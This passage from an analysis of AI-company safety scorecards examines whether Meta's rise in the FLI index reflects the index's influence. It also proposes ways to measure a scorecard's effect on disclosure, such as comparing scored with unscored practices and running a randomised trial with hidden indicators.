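| July 2026 | FLI ranks Meta fourth of nine, with 1.32 points |
| August 2026 | The EU can begin to penalise developers that break its rules on general-purpose AI |

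Meta would have risen to fourth even without improving, because xAI's score fell to 0.65 and Z.ai's to 0.88, both below Meta's previous score of 1.10. The change in rank is therefore not evidence that the index influenced Meta.

Meta's extra 0.22 points came from higher grades in four domains, while its grade fell in current harms and stayed at F for existential safety. The largest rise was in information sharing, from D- to D+, which added between 0.05 and 0.17 points to its overall score. Answering the survey is one of that domain's ten indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, answering could have added at most about 0.07 points directly, though Meta's answers may also have helped its governance grade.

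The survey answer is the only part of Meta's improvement that clearly happened because of the index. The language on whistleblowing almost certainly came from California's law. The new framework could be a response to regulation, FLI's criticism or new management. FLI's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after it reshuffled its leadership. Somebody at Meta may have used the low grades to argue for a better framework, but only insiders would know.

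### How to measure the effect

Researchers could estimate a scorecard's effect by comparing practices it covers with similar practices it doesn't, before and after publication:

effect = change in scored practices − change in unscored practices

Suppose that before grading starts, 30% of companies disclose the scored practices and 30% disclose the unscored ones. A year later, 50% disclose the scored practices and 42% the unscored ones. Disclosure of the scored practices rose by 20 points, but 12 of those points probably reflect a general trend, which leaves 8 points as the effect of grading.

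The 55 new indicators in the 2025 transparency index offer a good way to test whether grading changes what companies disclose. Researchers could use archived web pages to compare what companies disclosed on these topics before April 2025, when the index team began contacting them, with what they disclosed a year or two after the results came out. They would have to leave out anything that a new law also requires, and the people coding the pages shouldn't know which practices the index covers.

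Comparing changes in scored and unscored work could still misstate the effect of grading. A company that hires someone to improve its score may also become more open about things that aren't scored, which would make the effect look too small. If it instead moves staff away from unscored work, the effect would look too large. Researchers should therefore report the change in each kind of work as well as the difference between the two changes.

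A randomised trial would be more convincing. A publisher could draw up 100 indicators, tell companies about a random 50 and secretly track the rest. If the change in the share of companies disclosing an item typically varied by about 15 percentage points across indicators, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about eight points. Companies might complain about hidden criteria, but the publisher could leave these out of their scores and reveal them afterwards.

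Either study would mostly measure disclosure. To find out whether companies also become safer, researchers would need outcomes that companies can't improve by rewriting a document, such as how all their models behave on the same tests run by an outside tester. Interviews with the staff who decided to publish a policy or drop a promise would also help.
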